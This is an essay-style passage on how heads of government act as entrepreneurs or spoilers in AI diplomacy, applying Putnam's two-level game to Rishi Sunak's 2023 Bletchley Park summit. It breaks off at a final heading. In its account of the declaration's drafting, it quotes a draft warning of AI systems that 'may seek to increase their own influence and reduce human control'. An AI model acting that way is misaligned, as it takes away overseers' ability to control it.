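# Heads of government as entrepreneurs or spoilers in AI diplomacy

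## How a leader's own aims enter an international negotiation

Heads of government began holding summits on artificial intelligence (AI) in November 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, invited other governments and the leading companies to Bletchley Park to discuss the dangers of the most capable models. By February 2025, when President Emmanuel Macron hosted them in Paris, investment had largely replaced safety on the agenda. Models had become more capable in the meantime, so the technology alone does not explain the change.

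Much else changed in those fifteen months, including several of the participants. A host government drafts the statement and decides whom to invite, and any president or prime minister can decline to sign. Some of these choices follow from a country's wealth, industries or rivalries, and any leader would have made them, while others depend on who holds the office. Scholars of diplomacy were trying to separate the two long before there were talks on AI, mostly by studying talks on trade, arms and peace, and their terms apply to AI talks with a few changes.

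### Two tables

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described diplomacy as a two-level game in which a leader bargains with foreign governments and domestic groups at the same time. He pictured the leader at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and the other with party figures, legislators, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers. A concession that makes sense at the first table can lose the leader their job at the second. Leaders can vary their rhetoric a little between the tables, but they cannot make a concession at one and not at the other.

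Andrew Moravcsik (1994) observed in *Why the European Union Strengthens the State* that most theories of international cooperation treat each state as a single actor, and so concentrate on what states gain by cooperating or on the difficulty of getting them to act together. On that view, it hardly matters who holds office.

Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit at Bonn. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to extra public stimulus worth 1 percent of national output. President Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980, and the Japanese prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, pledged new efforts to reach 7 percent growth. The governments kept nearly all of these promises. Putnam found that in each capital a minority inside the government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but could not get it adopted without foreign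 pressure. That pressure would also have failed without the minority's support. Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus and let the others appear to push him into it.

Any agreement the leader brings back needs ratification, which Putnam defines as any domestic approval required for it to take effect, including but not limited to a vote in parliament. Ratification fails, for example, if trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has negotiated. Secret dealings between the American and Iranian governments over arms and hostages collapsed as soon as they became public, before anyone could vote. Ratification is not limited to democracies. In 1930 the Japanese military had a special say over the London Naval Treaty.

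A country's win-set is the set of all agreements that its domestic groups and institutions would accept if they had to say yes or no. They cannot amend a negotiated text, because a change by one side alone reopens the talks. They therefore compare the text with having no agreement, not with the text they would have liked best.

Suppose countries A and B are negotiating over AI safety, and any proposed text can be scored from 0 (no rules, as at present) to 10 (limits on AI development, verified by inspectors). Groups in A would ratify anything from 0 to 6, and groups in B anything from 4 to 10. Those in B think a text below 4 would be worse than none, perhaps because it would take the pressure off governments to do more. The two win-sets overlap from 4 to 6, so a deal is possible in that range.

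If A's legislature requires a larger majority, A's win-set shrinks to 0 to 5. The possible texts then run from 4 to 5, nearer to what A wants. A's negotiator gains from having less room because he can truthfully say that his legislature will accept no further concessions. Putnam credits this point to the economist Thomas Schelling, and American diplomats have often used the argument. In the Panama Canal talks, the secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that sixty-seven senators would have to accept the treaty. But if A's win-set shrinks again, to 0 to 3, it no longer overlaps B's and the talks fail.

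The less domestic groups would suffer from having no agreement, the fewer texts they will accept, and the smaller the win-set. Putnam expected large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements for this reason, and to drive harder bargains in those they make. Publicity can also shrink a win-set by drawing in people who do not much mind if the talks fail. Voting rules, such as the two-thirds requirement in the American Senate, affect its size too.

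Disagreement at home can enlarge a win-set. In Putnam's example with two possible texts, 45 percent of constituents like the first but prefer no agreement to the second, another 45 percent hold the reverse view, and the remaining 10 percent prefer either text to no agreement. Each text then has 55 percent support, so the negotiator could get either one approved. If instead 90 percent favour the first text and prefer no agreement to the second, only the first will pass. AI may well divide a country as in the first case, with some groups objecting that a text restrains companies too much and others that it restrains them too little. Where it does, the leader can choose between two quite different agreements.

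Most of the texts that have come out of AI summits are declarations, joint statements that create no legal duty. No legislature has to vote on a declaration, so a leader needs little formal approval at home to sign one. Leaders can therefore agree to more on their own authority, but their signatures are weak evidence of what their countries would do if following the text became burdensome.

### The leader's veto

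For most of his article, Putnam assumes a chief negotiator who has no views of his own and only wants a deal that people at home will approve. Towards the end he drops this assumption and lists three motives for negotiating, because talks are demanding and risky for a leader and it is fair to ask what the leader gets out of them.

A leader may want to improve his standing at home, either through the popularity a successful agreement brings or through its results, such as faster growth. He may want to tip the domestic balance towards a policy he favours but cannot pass unaided. Schmidt did this in 1978, as did Italian conservatives in 1974 and 1977, when they used the International Monetary Fund's demands to obtain measures they could not have won otherwise. Or he may have his own idea of the national interest and pursue it even at a political loss. Putnam thinks this best explains Carter's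 efforts for the Panama Canal Treaty and Woodrow Wilson's commitment to the Treaty of Versailles. When these motives conflict, Putnam expects leaders to put domestic politics first as a rule, because their jobs usually depend on it.

A leader can have all three motives at an AI summit. A host may enjoy the attention, may want foreign backing for a law that his own ministries are resisting (or for his refusal to pass one), and may also believe what he says about the technology. Outsiders will find it hard to tell these motives apart until they favor different actions, as when a leader keeps pressing for a text after it has stopped helping him at home.

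The chief negotiator in effect has a veto, because an agreement does not normally reach ratification unless he or she puts it forward. Putnam gives the example of Woodrow Wilson. In 1919, perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate favoured ratifying the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, which Britain and France could accept. Wilson refused them, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing". The treaty failed in the Senate even though the win-sets, the ranges of terms each side could ratify, overlapped.

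A leader's power to veto an agreement has limits. A leader who rejects an agreement that the public badly wants may lose office for it, and if the other side knows this, it can hold out for better terms. American discontent over the Vietnam War affected the settlement reached at the Paris talks in this way.

A leader's existing supporters also limit which agreements he will put forward, even among those he could get ratified. Putnam imagines a trade deal that helps Silicon Valley and hurts Aliquippa, a steel town in Pennsylvania. Ronald Reagan would have found such a deal easy, because he could add Californian professionals to his supporters and had no hope of winning over the steelworkers anyway. Walter Mondale, his Democratic opponent in 1984, might have been unable to benefit politically from the same deal, even though the country and its win-set were the same, because his coalition was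 different. A president who relies on technology investors and one who relies on trade unions would differ in a similar way over an AI safety agreement.

### Agents, doves and hawks

Moravcsik turned these observations into a classification in his opening chapter to *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), a volume of case studies that Putnam edited with Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson. Alongside the country's win-set, he defined the leader's "acceptability set", which contains all the agreements that the leader, as chief negotiator, personally prefers to no agreement. David Roesch makes a similar refinement in *The Six-Party Talks*, a paper on the negotiations over North Korea's nuclear programme. He separates the government's own win-set from that of the domestic "principal" it answers to, and looks at where the two overlap.

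A leader is an agent if his acceptability set reflects what the middle of domestic opinion would accept. He is a dove if it extends beyond the domestic win-set towards the other side's. He is a hawk if it stays inside the domestic win-set and away from the other side's, so he will refuse some agreements his own country would ratify.

Suppose that countries A and B have their original domestic win-sets, 0 to 6 in A and 4 to 10 in B, and that B's leader will sign whatever his country would ratify. A's leader has an ideal text and accepts any text closer to it than 0 is. If his ideal is 1.5, he accepts texts between 0 and 3. In general, he accepts texts up to twice his ideal.

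| Ideal of A's leader | Texts the leader accepts | Texts on which a deal is possible | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | up to 3 | none | hawk |
| 2.5 | up to 5 | 4 to 5 | hawk |
| 3 | up to 6 | 4 to 6 | agent |
| 5 | up to 10 | 4 to 6 | dove |
| 8 | the whole scale | 4 to 6 | dove |

A leader with an ideal of 1.5 blocks a deal that groups at home would have approved. Someone who saw only the failure could easily blame domestic opposition, because the talks would also have failed if A's win-set had stopped at 3. A leader with an ideal of 2.5 is also a hawk, but he is useful to A because he leaves room for a deal and pulls it towards A's side, much as the stricter legislature did.

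The leader whose ideal is 5 counts as a dove, since he would sign texts that his country would reject. This makes little practical difference, because A will ratify the text he likes best. A leader whose ideal is 8 is in a harder position. He can get 6 at once, but he must widen A's win-set to get anything better.

Putnam describes several ways a leader can win domestic support for an agreement. One is to campaign for it, as Wilson did without success on a speaking tour across the country in 1919. Another is to add something to the agreement that attracts new supporters, which Putnam calls synergistic linkage. In 1978, some opponents of free oil prices were open to dropping their opposition in return for more export jobs, which depended on faster growth abroad that only an international deal could offer. Similarly, an AI safety agreement might include access to chips or data centres, to give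 people with no interest in safety a reason to vote for it.

"Hawk" and "dove" describe a leader's position relative to his own country and its negotiating partner, not his temper, his views on war, or whether he favors safety rules. In country B, where domestic groups insist on at least a 4, the dove is the leader who would settle for a 2.

### Strength at home

A leader who wants an agreement must also be able to deliver it. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, where a government breaks its word because it benefits from doing so, from involuntary defection, where the leader meant what he promised but could not get it approved. In a well-known case of involuntary defection, Congress declined to abolish an American customs rule that negotiators had bargained away in the Kennedy Round of trade talks. The two kinds are hard to tell apart, and a leader who has changed his mind has good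 reason to blame his parliament.

Putnam notes that a leader's political weakness at home can be an asset abroad when the public is known to be hard-line. During the 1954 talks over Trieste, the Italian government told its partners that it might lose the election unless they made some concession, and the British negotiator recalled that this argument nearly always worked. *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, explains the effect. A foreign adversary would rather deal with a dove than with the hawk who might replace him, so it has an incentive to concede more now to keep the dove in office.

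In the formal model of *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023), hawks are better placed than doves to renegotiate an agreement after an election, because only hawks can credibly threaten to walk away. If voters are forward-looking, this advantage can lead a hawk to reject a pre-election deal that would benefit both sides. In extreme cases, hawks accept worse deals than doves would.

*To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025), published in *International Security*, argues that to make peace a leader must be both able to deliver at home and willing to agree abroad. Hawks have the advantage in delivering at home, while doves are more willing to agree. The usual view in this literature is that hawks make peace more easily because nobody at home suspects them of being soft. The article tests this view against the end of the Cold War. Reagan fits it, but Mikhail Gorbachev, who did at least as much to bring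 about the reconciliation, was a dove.

A leader's domestic standing depends on his control of the legislature, his party's support and his time left in office, as well as his poll numbers. How much each matters depends on what the agreement requires. A prime minister who is certain to lose the next election can still host a summit and sign a declaration, but he will find it much harder to pass a law to implement the declaration or to persuade other governments that his successor will care about it.

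### Where the model needs adjusting

Putnam's model describes a negotiation between two governments, but dozens take part in AI summits. Either leader can block a two-country treaty by refusing it. If one government refuses a summit declaration, the others can still publish it without that government's name. How much the refusal matters depends on which government refuses. A statement on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, loses most of its reach if the country where companies build those models stays out.

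Jeffrey Knopf (1993), in *Beyond two-level games*, raised a related objection based on the American-Soviet talks of the 1980s on medium-range nuclear missiles. He argued that Putnam's scheme leaves out third parties such as allies, and that scholars who use it focus almost entirely on how chief negotiators manipulate the game. Knopf interviewed twenty-three American officials about arms control, and seventeen brought up the missile talks or European pressure unprompted. Protesters in Europe had strengthened one side of an argument inside the Reagan administration. In Knopf's account, people who are not leaders can thus set the agenda, sometimes in another country.

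In AI talks, the same few companies advise many of the governments involved, and researchers who warn of the dangers do so in several capitals at once. Putnam noticed a similar pattern in mining negotiations, where a multinational firm might privately advise both the host government and its own home government. Before crediting a leader with an idea, one should check whether someone else had already been promoting it to several governments.

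David Milne's *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (2011) uses archival records of the early talks on Vietnam to challenge Putnam's theory as a whole. Putnam had called his two tables a metaphor and left the formal theory to others. The metaphor is still useful for organising a case because it separates what the country would have accepted from what the leader would have accepted.

### Entrepreneurs and policy windows

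A leader who wants others to do more than they plan to can try to make that happen. In 1991, Oran Young, a political scientist who studied how international environmental regimes form, distinguished three kinds of leadership. Structural leaders turn their country's power into bargaining leverage, and intellectual leaders supply the ideas. Entrepreneurial leaders work on the negotiation itself. They put an issue on the agenda, draw attention to it, devise formulas that several parties can accept and line up support. Young was describing individuals, not states, so a skilled diplomat from a small country could be an entrepreneurial leader.

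John Kingdon had already used the word "entrepreneur" in a 1984 book on how issues reach the agenda of the American government. His policy entrepreneurs invest time, energy, reputation and sometimes money in the hope of getting a policy they want. Kingdon thought that they seldom create their own opportunities. He described three streams that run largely independently of each other: problems gain and lose public attention, specialists work on proposals whether or not anyone has asked for them, and the political mood shifts with elections and changes of government. The three may briefly coincide, so that people recognise a problem, a proposal is ready and the mood favours action. Kingdon called this a policy window. A skilled entrepreneur has the proposal ready and connects it to the problem before the window closes.

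In AI diplomacy, an entrepreneur is a leader who devotes time, money or political capital to bringing about an agreement that others were not about to make. The last condition is the hardest to meet. A head of government has a large staff, a press corps and the power to convene, so he can easily put his name to an agreement that was already coming. If conditions already favored an agreement and three other governments were drafting invitations, little would have changed without the leader who sent his first. He has a better claim to be an entrepreneur if colleagues were advising against the effort, or if nobody else was willing to invite a government whose presence was controversial.

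### Spoilers

The opposite term, "spoiler", comes from the study of civil wars. In 1997, Stephen Stedman used it for leaders and factions who think a negotiated peace threatens their power, outlook or interests, and who use violence to wreck it. He separated spoilers inside a peace process, who have signed up to it, from those who attack it from outside.

Two parts of Stedman's definition of a spoiler don't fit AI diplomacy. Nobody in these talks uses violence. Stedman could also assume that a peace was worth protecting, whereas a text on AI may be vague, premature or harmful, and a leader who blocks it may be right. Here, a spoiler is a leader who blocks, weakens or diverts an agreement that the other parties were ready to make, and the term implies no blame. The other parties' readiness is still essential but can be hard to prove. Governments that dislike a text are often happy to let a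 bolder government refuse it for them, in which case the leader who refuses is not a spoiler.

A leader can spoil an agreement in three ways. The plainest is to refuse to sign, which everyone can see and which does the leader little political harm if his supporters approve.

A leader can also dilute the text and then sign it. In the example above, A's leader might weaken the text from 6 to 4, the weakest that B would still ratify, and both governments would sign. Anyone counting signatures would record a success. Detecting the dilution requires comparing the final text with earlier drafts, or with what the same governments had signed a year before.

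A leader can also build a rival forum with other members or other aims. This works more slowly but can do more damage to the original talks, because it gives other governments an alternative. They lose less if the original talks fail, so by Putnam's reasoning their win-sets there shrink.

A spoiler who founds a rival forum is also an entrepreneur, since he is trying to bring about an agreement of his own. The two terms describe what a leader did to a particular agreement, so one leader can be both. Woodrow Wilson did more than anyone to put the League of Nations into the Versailles Treaty, and then blocked the only version that the Senate would have passed.

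### Four questions for each case

Researchers need to find out what a leader wanted, how strong he was at home, what governments agreed to or refused, and what another leader in the same office would probably have done. They can look for the first three in the historical record, though it may be poor. The fourth concerns something that did not happen, and Putnam admitted that his own claims about Bonn were "necessarily harder to establish" for this reason.

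A leader of country A leaves room for a deal only if his ideal is above 2. Replacing a leader at 8 with one at 5 would change what A's government asks for and perhaps the final text, but there would be an agreement either way. Replacing a leader at 1.5 with one at 2.5 is a much smaller change of opinion, yet it decides whether there is an agreement at all. To show that a leader determined whether there was a deal, one therefore has to know whether his likely replacements stood on the other side of that threshold, not just that he held strong or unusual views.

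Whoever might have held office instead of a given leader would usually not be very different, because countries do not pick their leaders at random. Keisuke Iida (1994), in *Are Negotiators Hawkish or Moderate?*, pointed out that domestic groups can shape an agreement before talks begin by choosing the negotiator, and that this serves them as well as a vote on the result. A party that distrusts international rules will tend to choose a leader who shares that distrust. If the leader then vetoes an agreement, the decision looks personal but in good part reflects the party's views. The most informative comparisons for judging a leader's own influence are with a rival who nearly won the office, or with a predecessor or successor from the same party who faced the same choice.

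It is also a mistake to ask what percentage of an outcome a leader caused. After the Bonn summit, two Japanese officials tried to divide the credit in a similar way. One attributed the result 70 percent to foreign pressure and 30 percent to domestic politics, and the other guessed it was half and half. If Putnam is right that the agreement needed both, neither split means much. Nor would a percentage mean much for a leader who could act only because conditions were favorable.

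Much of what the public takes to be a leader's position comes from ministers, envoys and advisers. They may be repeating instructions, or pursuing aims of their own that the leader has not thought about. An administration's line is therefore evidence of what the leader was willing to allow, but only weak evidence of what he believed. Before the Bonn summit, American negotiators occasionally asked their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports, while the president's closest political aides opposed the policy this pressure was meant to produce. A foreign government listening to both would have heard two American positions. Putnam adds that Carter may not have fully understood what his pledge at Bonn would mean at home.

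## Rishi Sunak and the Bletchley Park summit of 2023

Rishi Sunak became British prime minister in October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March 2023 his government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which signalled that regulation would be light. *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger, 2024) lists two earlier British plans, an industrial strategy from 2017 and a national AI strategy from 2021. By October 2023, however, Sunak was asking more than two dozen other governments to declare that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

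### The meeting of 24 May

On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, visited Downing Street together. Sunak described the visit three years later in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of Tools and Weapons, a podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. By his account, the three men wanted to warn him that their models were improving faster than they had expected and that governments had to prepare for the risks. He thought about it overnight and told his staff the next day that world leaders needed a meeting devoted to the subject. By the time of the interview Sunak was advising both Microsoft and Anthropic, so he and Smith had some interest in a story in which the companies gave the first warning.

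Two people with knowledge of the meeting gave TIME a different version for *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). They recalled that after some polite talk about the British economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks of AI. He asked why they had signed a declaration ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the magazine, he also invited them to a summit Britain was planning for November.

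If he did, he had decided on the summit before the meeting, not the morning after. The magazine's version also has a problem, because the declaration came out only the following week. Sunak may have known of it in advance, or the informants may have merged two conversations. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a statement from the day of the meeting, lists "existential threats" among the topics and describes Britain as well placed to lead the international discussion, but it does not mention a summit and so does not settle the matter.

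Other leaders were hearing the same warnings. Altman and Amodei had visited the White House earlier in May with the heads of Microsoft and Google, according to a White House readout. In March, 1,000 technology leaders, including Elon Musk, had signed an open letter on the dangers of AI. Dragos Tudorache, who was helping steer the European Union's AI law through the European Parliament, complained in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) that Sunak sounded the alarm in earnest only after that letter. Sunak stood out because he announced a summit within two weeks of the Downing Street meeting.

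### From a global regulator to a statement on risks

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, while visiting President Joe Biden in Washington. ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported that he hoped for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European governments fund jointly. Five days later he opened a technology conference in London. According to the preview in Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023), his speech presented Britain as both the intellectual and the geographical home of AI regulation.

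Sunak told Smith that the only resistance came from inside the British government, where people were nervous about arranging a global summit on an unfamiliar subject in six months. Biden promised to send his vice-president, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was supportive from the start. Preparations looked less smooth at the time. A week before the summit, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, wrote in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (2023) that Vice-President Kamala Harris had confirmed her attendance only that day and that von der Leyen still had not confirmed hers.

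By then Sunak had trimmed his aims. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak (2023) asked for an international statement on the nature of the risks and an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, but he did not mention the global regulator or the research centre. He quoted the experts' warning about "the risk of extinction from AI", then told the public not to lose sleep over it.

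Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate AI, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The state would first learn to test the models. His government had already put £100 million into a taskforce, which TIME described as modelled on the country's COVID-19 vaccine unit. He now promised to turn this work into "the world's first AI Safety Institute".

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the estate where Alan Turing and his colleagues broke German codes during the Second World War. Sunak thought the site would attract technologists and remind everyone of Britain's history in computing.

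### Eighteen points behind

When the summit opened, Sunak's Conservative Party trailed Labour by about 18 points in the polls and had recently lost several by-elections. The law required a general election by January 2025, less than fifteen months away. Sunak had taken over mid-term after Liz Truss resigned and had never won a general election as party leader.

This weakness barely limited what Sunak could sign, since a declaration needs no vote in parliament, but it may have kept some leaders away. Gill doubted whether a prime minister near the end of his term had the stature to convene world leaders. Of the other six G7 heads of government, only Italy's Giorgia Meloni attended. Passing a new law would have tested Sunak's strength more, but he did not want one. His AI minister, Jonathan Berry, said the government planned no AI bill for the coming session of parliament.

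A desire to win votes does not explain the summit well. Gill thought the summit "hardly likely to be a significant vote-winner". In a Survation poll reported by the New Statesman, 71 percent of respondents wanted technology companies to put quality and safety first even if it took longer, while 12 percent preferred rapid innovation. A leader looking for votes on this issue would probably have promised binding rules, as Labour was doing.

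It is hard to tell a wish for a legacy from a belief in the policy, because both are reasons to hold a summit. Gill wrote that trying to lead the world on AI might have been Sunak's best chance of being remembered for something, but that the prime minister should also be taken at his word. Sunak's government funded the taskforce before he announced the summit and then made it permanent, with about ten times the budget of its American counterpart by TIME's estimate. Such work earns no headlines, which suggests that he wanted more than publicity.

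Other choices fit the legacy explanation better, such as the haste, or the evening he spent interviewing Musk for an audience on Musk's social network. In the interview *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026), Sunak said that a prime minister can push through only a handful of personal priorities, that AI should be one of them, and that he wished he had done more about it. He seems to have believed in the cause, and to have chosen a leaders' summit at six months' notice because he had little time left. He also had an economic motive, saying openly in October that a reputation for safe AI would bring jobs and investment to Britain.

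### Frontier AI, a short guest list and China

Sunak limited the agenda to frontier AI and focused mostly on its extreme dangers. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said before the summit that the prime minister did not want to duplicate the work of the G7, which was drafting a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies. The narrow focus also made agreement easier. Governments that disagree about privacy or censorship can still agree that a chatbot should not help anyone build a biological weapon, and few would have to change their domestic laws to say so. In 2026, Sunak and Smith both argued that each topic added to such an agenda makes the group harder to hold together.

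Negotiators softened the text before the summit. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted passages from a draft dated 16 October. The word "dangerous" occurs four times in those passages but never in the final Declaration, which calls the capabilities of AI models "significant" or "potentially harmful". The draft also warned of AI systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The final version changed this to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". But Sunak kept the phrase he most wanted, about the potential for "catastrophic" harm. The final text also covers fairness, bias and privacy, so the narrow focus did not exclude these subjects entirely.

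About a hundred people attended, including company executives. Sunak reasoned that governments had built the atomic bomb but private companies were building AI, so a meeting of governments alone would achieve little. The short guest list left out people with other concerns. Hardman noted in *What has Sunak's AI summit achieved?* that the government had not invited the Trades Union Congress, which allowed the unions to say that Sunak was not interested in jobs. Harris's office helped get civil society leaders invited, according to an unnamed source in ITPro Today.

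Inviting China was his riskiest choice. Conservatives who wanted a harder line on Beijing objected, and some officials in Washington had doubts. Sunak told Smith that leaving China out would have been "the path of least resistance" and that hardly anyone would have complained. He argued to Biden, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan that China was the other country where companies were developing this technology, so any rules would eventually have to include it.

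China's presence limited the Declaration to what both Beijing and Washington would sign. Sunak therefore held separate sessions on the second day for a smaller group of like-minded governments. China signed the Declaration but took no part in the arrangement on testing. This let Sunak secure both a broad agreement and a more specific one, though the specific one applied to no Chinese company. The smaller group also did not include India or any government from Africa or Latin America.

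### What governments and companies agreed

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union adopted *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Japan, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The signatories resolved to cooperate more closely to identify and understand the risks of frontier AI and "as appropriate act" on them. They also agreed to support an international network of research on frontier safety and keep up a global dialogue, and they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. Each country would develop its own policies according to its circumstances and laws. They said developers of frontier models had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans. The Declaration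 contains no thresholds or penalties, and no deadline for any of this work, so a government could sign it without changing anything it was doing.

*Safety Testing* (2023), a statement the UK government issued as chair of the second day, sets out the arrangement on testing. Ten countries and the European Union took part, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models before and after release. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in their own testing capacity, and they plan to share results where they can do so safely.

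Sunak has described the summit's outcome on model testing in stronger terms than the chair's statement did. In his closing address, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), he called it a "landmark agreement" to test new models before their release. In 2026 he recalled an agreement that companies would share their models with government institutes before deployment. The chair's statement contains no such promise from the companies. The government's report to parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023), came closer to Sunak's version. It stated that the companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and that those present had made commitments to the British institute in particular. All of this was voluntary. The chair's statement also gave each government the task of ensuring outside evaluation of models developed in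 its country. Most of the companies were American, so most of that work would fall to the US government.

Britain's access to the models depended on what officials could negotiate with each company. TIME reported that the three chief executives had promised "early or priority access" in the spring without settling what the phrase meant. Officials then asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and the companies' most valuable asset. The companies refused. Officials found that they could run the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. In the eventual compromise, the companies agreed not to log the government's tests, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information.

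The AI Safety Institute that grew out of the taskforce had tested sixteen models by January 2025, at least three of them before their public launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that such tests can find dangers but cannot rule them out. The institute often did not disclose its findings or whether the companies had acted on them.

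The governments also agreed to support a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Britain appointed Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) specified that a group of academics would summarise existing research with advice from a panel of national representatives, and that Britain would provide the secretariat. The scientific report would make no policy recommendations, which made it easier for governments with opposing policies to support. It later became the International AI Safety Report.

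South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next in-person meeting a year later. This roughly matched Britain's request for follow-up meetings every six months.

### Washington's announcements

Sunak had sought and won Biden's support in Washington in June, but the Biden administration did not intend to follow a British lead. On 30 October, two days before the summit, Biden signed an executive order on AI that empowered the federal government to set security standards and privacy protections. On 1 November Harris gave a speech about American policy, choosing to speak in London instead of at Bletchley to get more press attention. The same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the summit that the United States would set up its own safety institute. She said that countries had to cooperate, but that "we will compete as nations".

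Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the Americans had "definitely cut across the summit". The article, *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), also reported denials from both sides. A British official said that Washington had told London about its institute months earlier and had timed the announcement to coincide with the summit. If so, when Sunak promised the world's first institute, he knew that a second would follow within days. Hardman wrote that Sunak had proposed a single institute and now had to present two as a success.

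The difference in power between Britain and the United States explains most of this. British AI companies attracted $4.4 billion of investment in 2022, less than a tenth of the American figure. Almost any American president would have wanted to keep control over the testing of American models, and Britain would have had to accept that under almost any prime minister. Sunak could call a summit and choose its guests and agenda, but he could not move the centre of AI oversight to London.

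Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, took a more generous view of the week's events in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He suggested that a smaller country's initiative had forced the superpower to act. This is a more plausible explanation for the timing of the announcements than for their content, since the executive order covered bias, jobs and national security, which the White House had its own reasons to address.

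### After the defeat of July 2024

Labour won the general election of July 2024 by a landslide, and Keir Starmer became prime minister. The party had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. According to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*, the new government pulled an AI bill from its first legislative programme at the last minute. Two years later, Francis Elliott reported in an interview with Sunak that Starmer had largely followed his predecessor's hands-off approach. Britain declined to sign the declaration produced at the Paris summit of February 2025.

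The institute outlasted Sunak. Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025 and kept some of the officials who had organised the summit. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), written as Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in July 2026, called the institute the anchor of Britain's influence on AI governance. Earlier that year, the institute had been the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, which are exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. More than a hundred experts now write the International AI Safety Report, with advice from a panel nominated by over thirty governments.

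The summits continued in Seoul, Paris and Delhi, but the hosts changed the themes, and "safety" dropped out of the official name after Bletchley. Sunak had also hoped that countries would accept one another's test results, as they do for aircraft certification. In 2026 he could say only that institutes were developing at different speeds and that he hoped the conversation was taking place.

In October 2023 Gill proposed judging the summit a success if, in three years' time, Britain was at the forefront of an IPCC-style network and secretariat that set the global agenda. Three years on, Britain has the network and a leading place in it, but the network does not set the agenda, which other hosts have changed more than once.

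### Critics and defenders

Many researchers and campaigners objected that Sunak had chosen the wrong dangers. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, said before the summit that AI was "already causing problems in the present" and called for democratic regulation. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* later argued that talk of existential risk in 2023 had often distracted from the harms of corporate control and from enforcing existing laws. Martin, who defended the summit, shared part of this worry. He wrote that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came and had neglected the ordinary software flaws behind everyday theft and disruption.

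At least one of the risks on Sunak's list turned out to be near. The Declaration singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and less than three years later Anthropic held back the general release of Mythos because of what it could do to software. That helps the case for testing models before release, but it does not answer the critics who wanted action on bias or jobs, nor does it support the fear of extinction.

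Critics also suspected that Sunak was courting the industry. He invited company heads but not the unions, rejected new laws, and asked Musk on stage for his opinion of the decision to invite China. The dispute over model weights showed how little the government could demand. TIME reported that officials thought keeping the companies friendly was more important than pressing them and risking the loss of access. Sunak later worked for two of the companies, which adds to the suspicion but cannot show what he was thinking in 2023. The government published its light-touch white paper two months before the Downing Street meeting, so the companies did not talk him out of regulating there.

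Sunak argues that the institute won the companies' trust because it was not a regulator. His argument has some merit, since no other government had comparable access at the time. The drawback was that Britain could learn about a dangerous model but had no legal power to stop its release.

The summit's defenders judged it against the alternatives. Gill (2023) wrote afterwards in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that two weeks earlier the same package would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible. He added that British influence might already have peaked. Martin thought the alternative to Bletchley was no meeting at all, because Britain had not competed with anyone to host it. He is right that no other government was planning a similar summit, though the G7 was working on its code of conduct and the European Union on its law. Neither effort included China.

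### Would another prime minister have called it?

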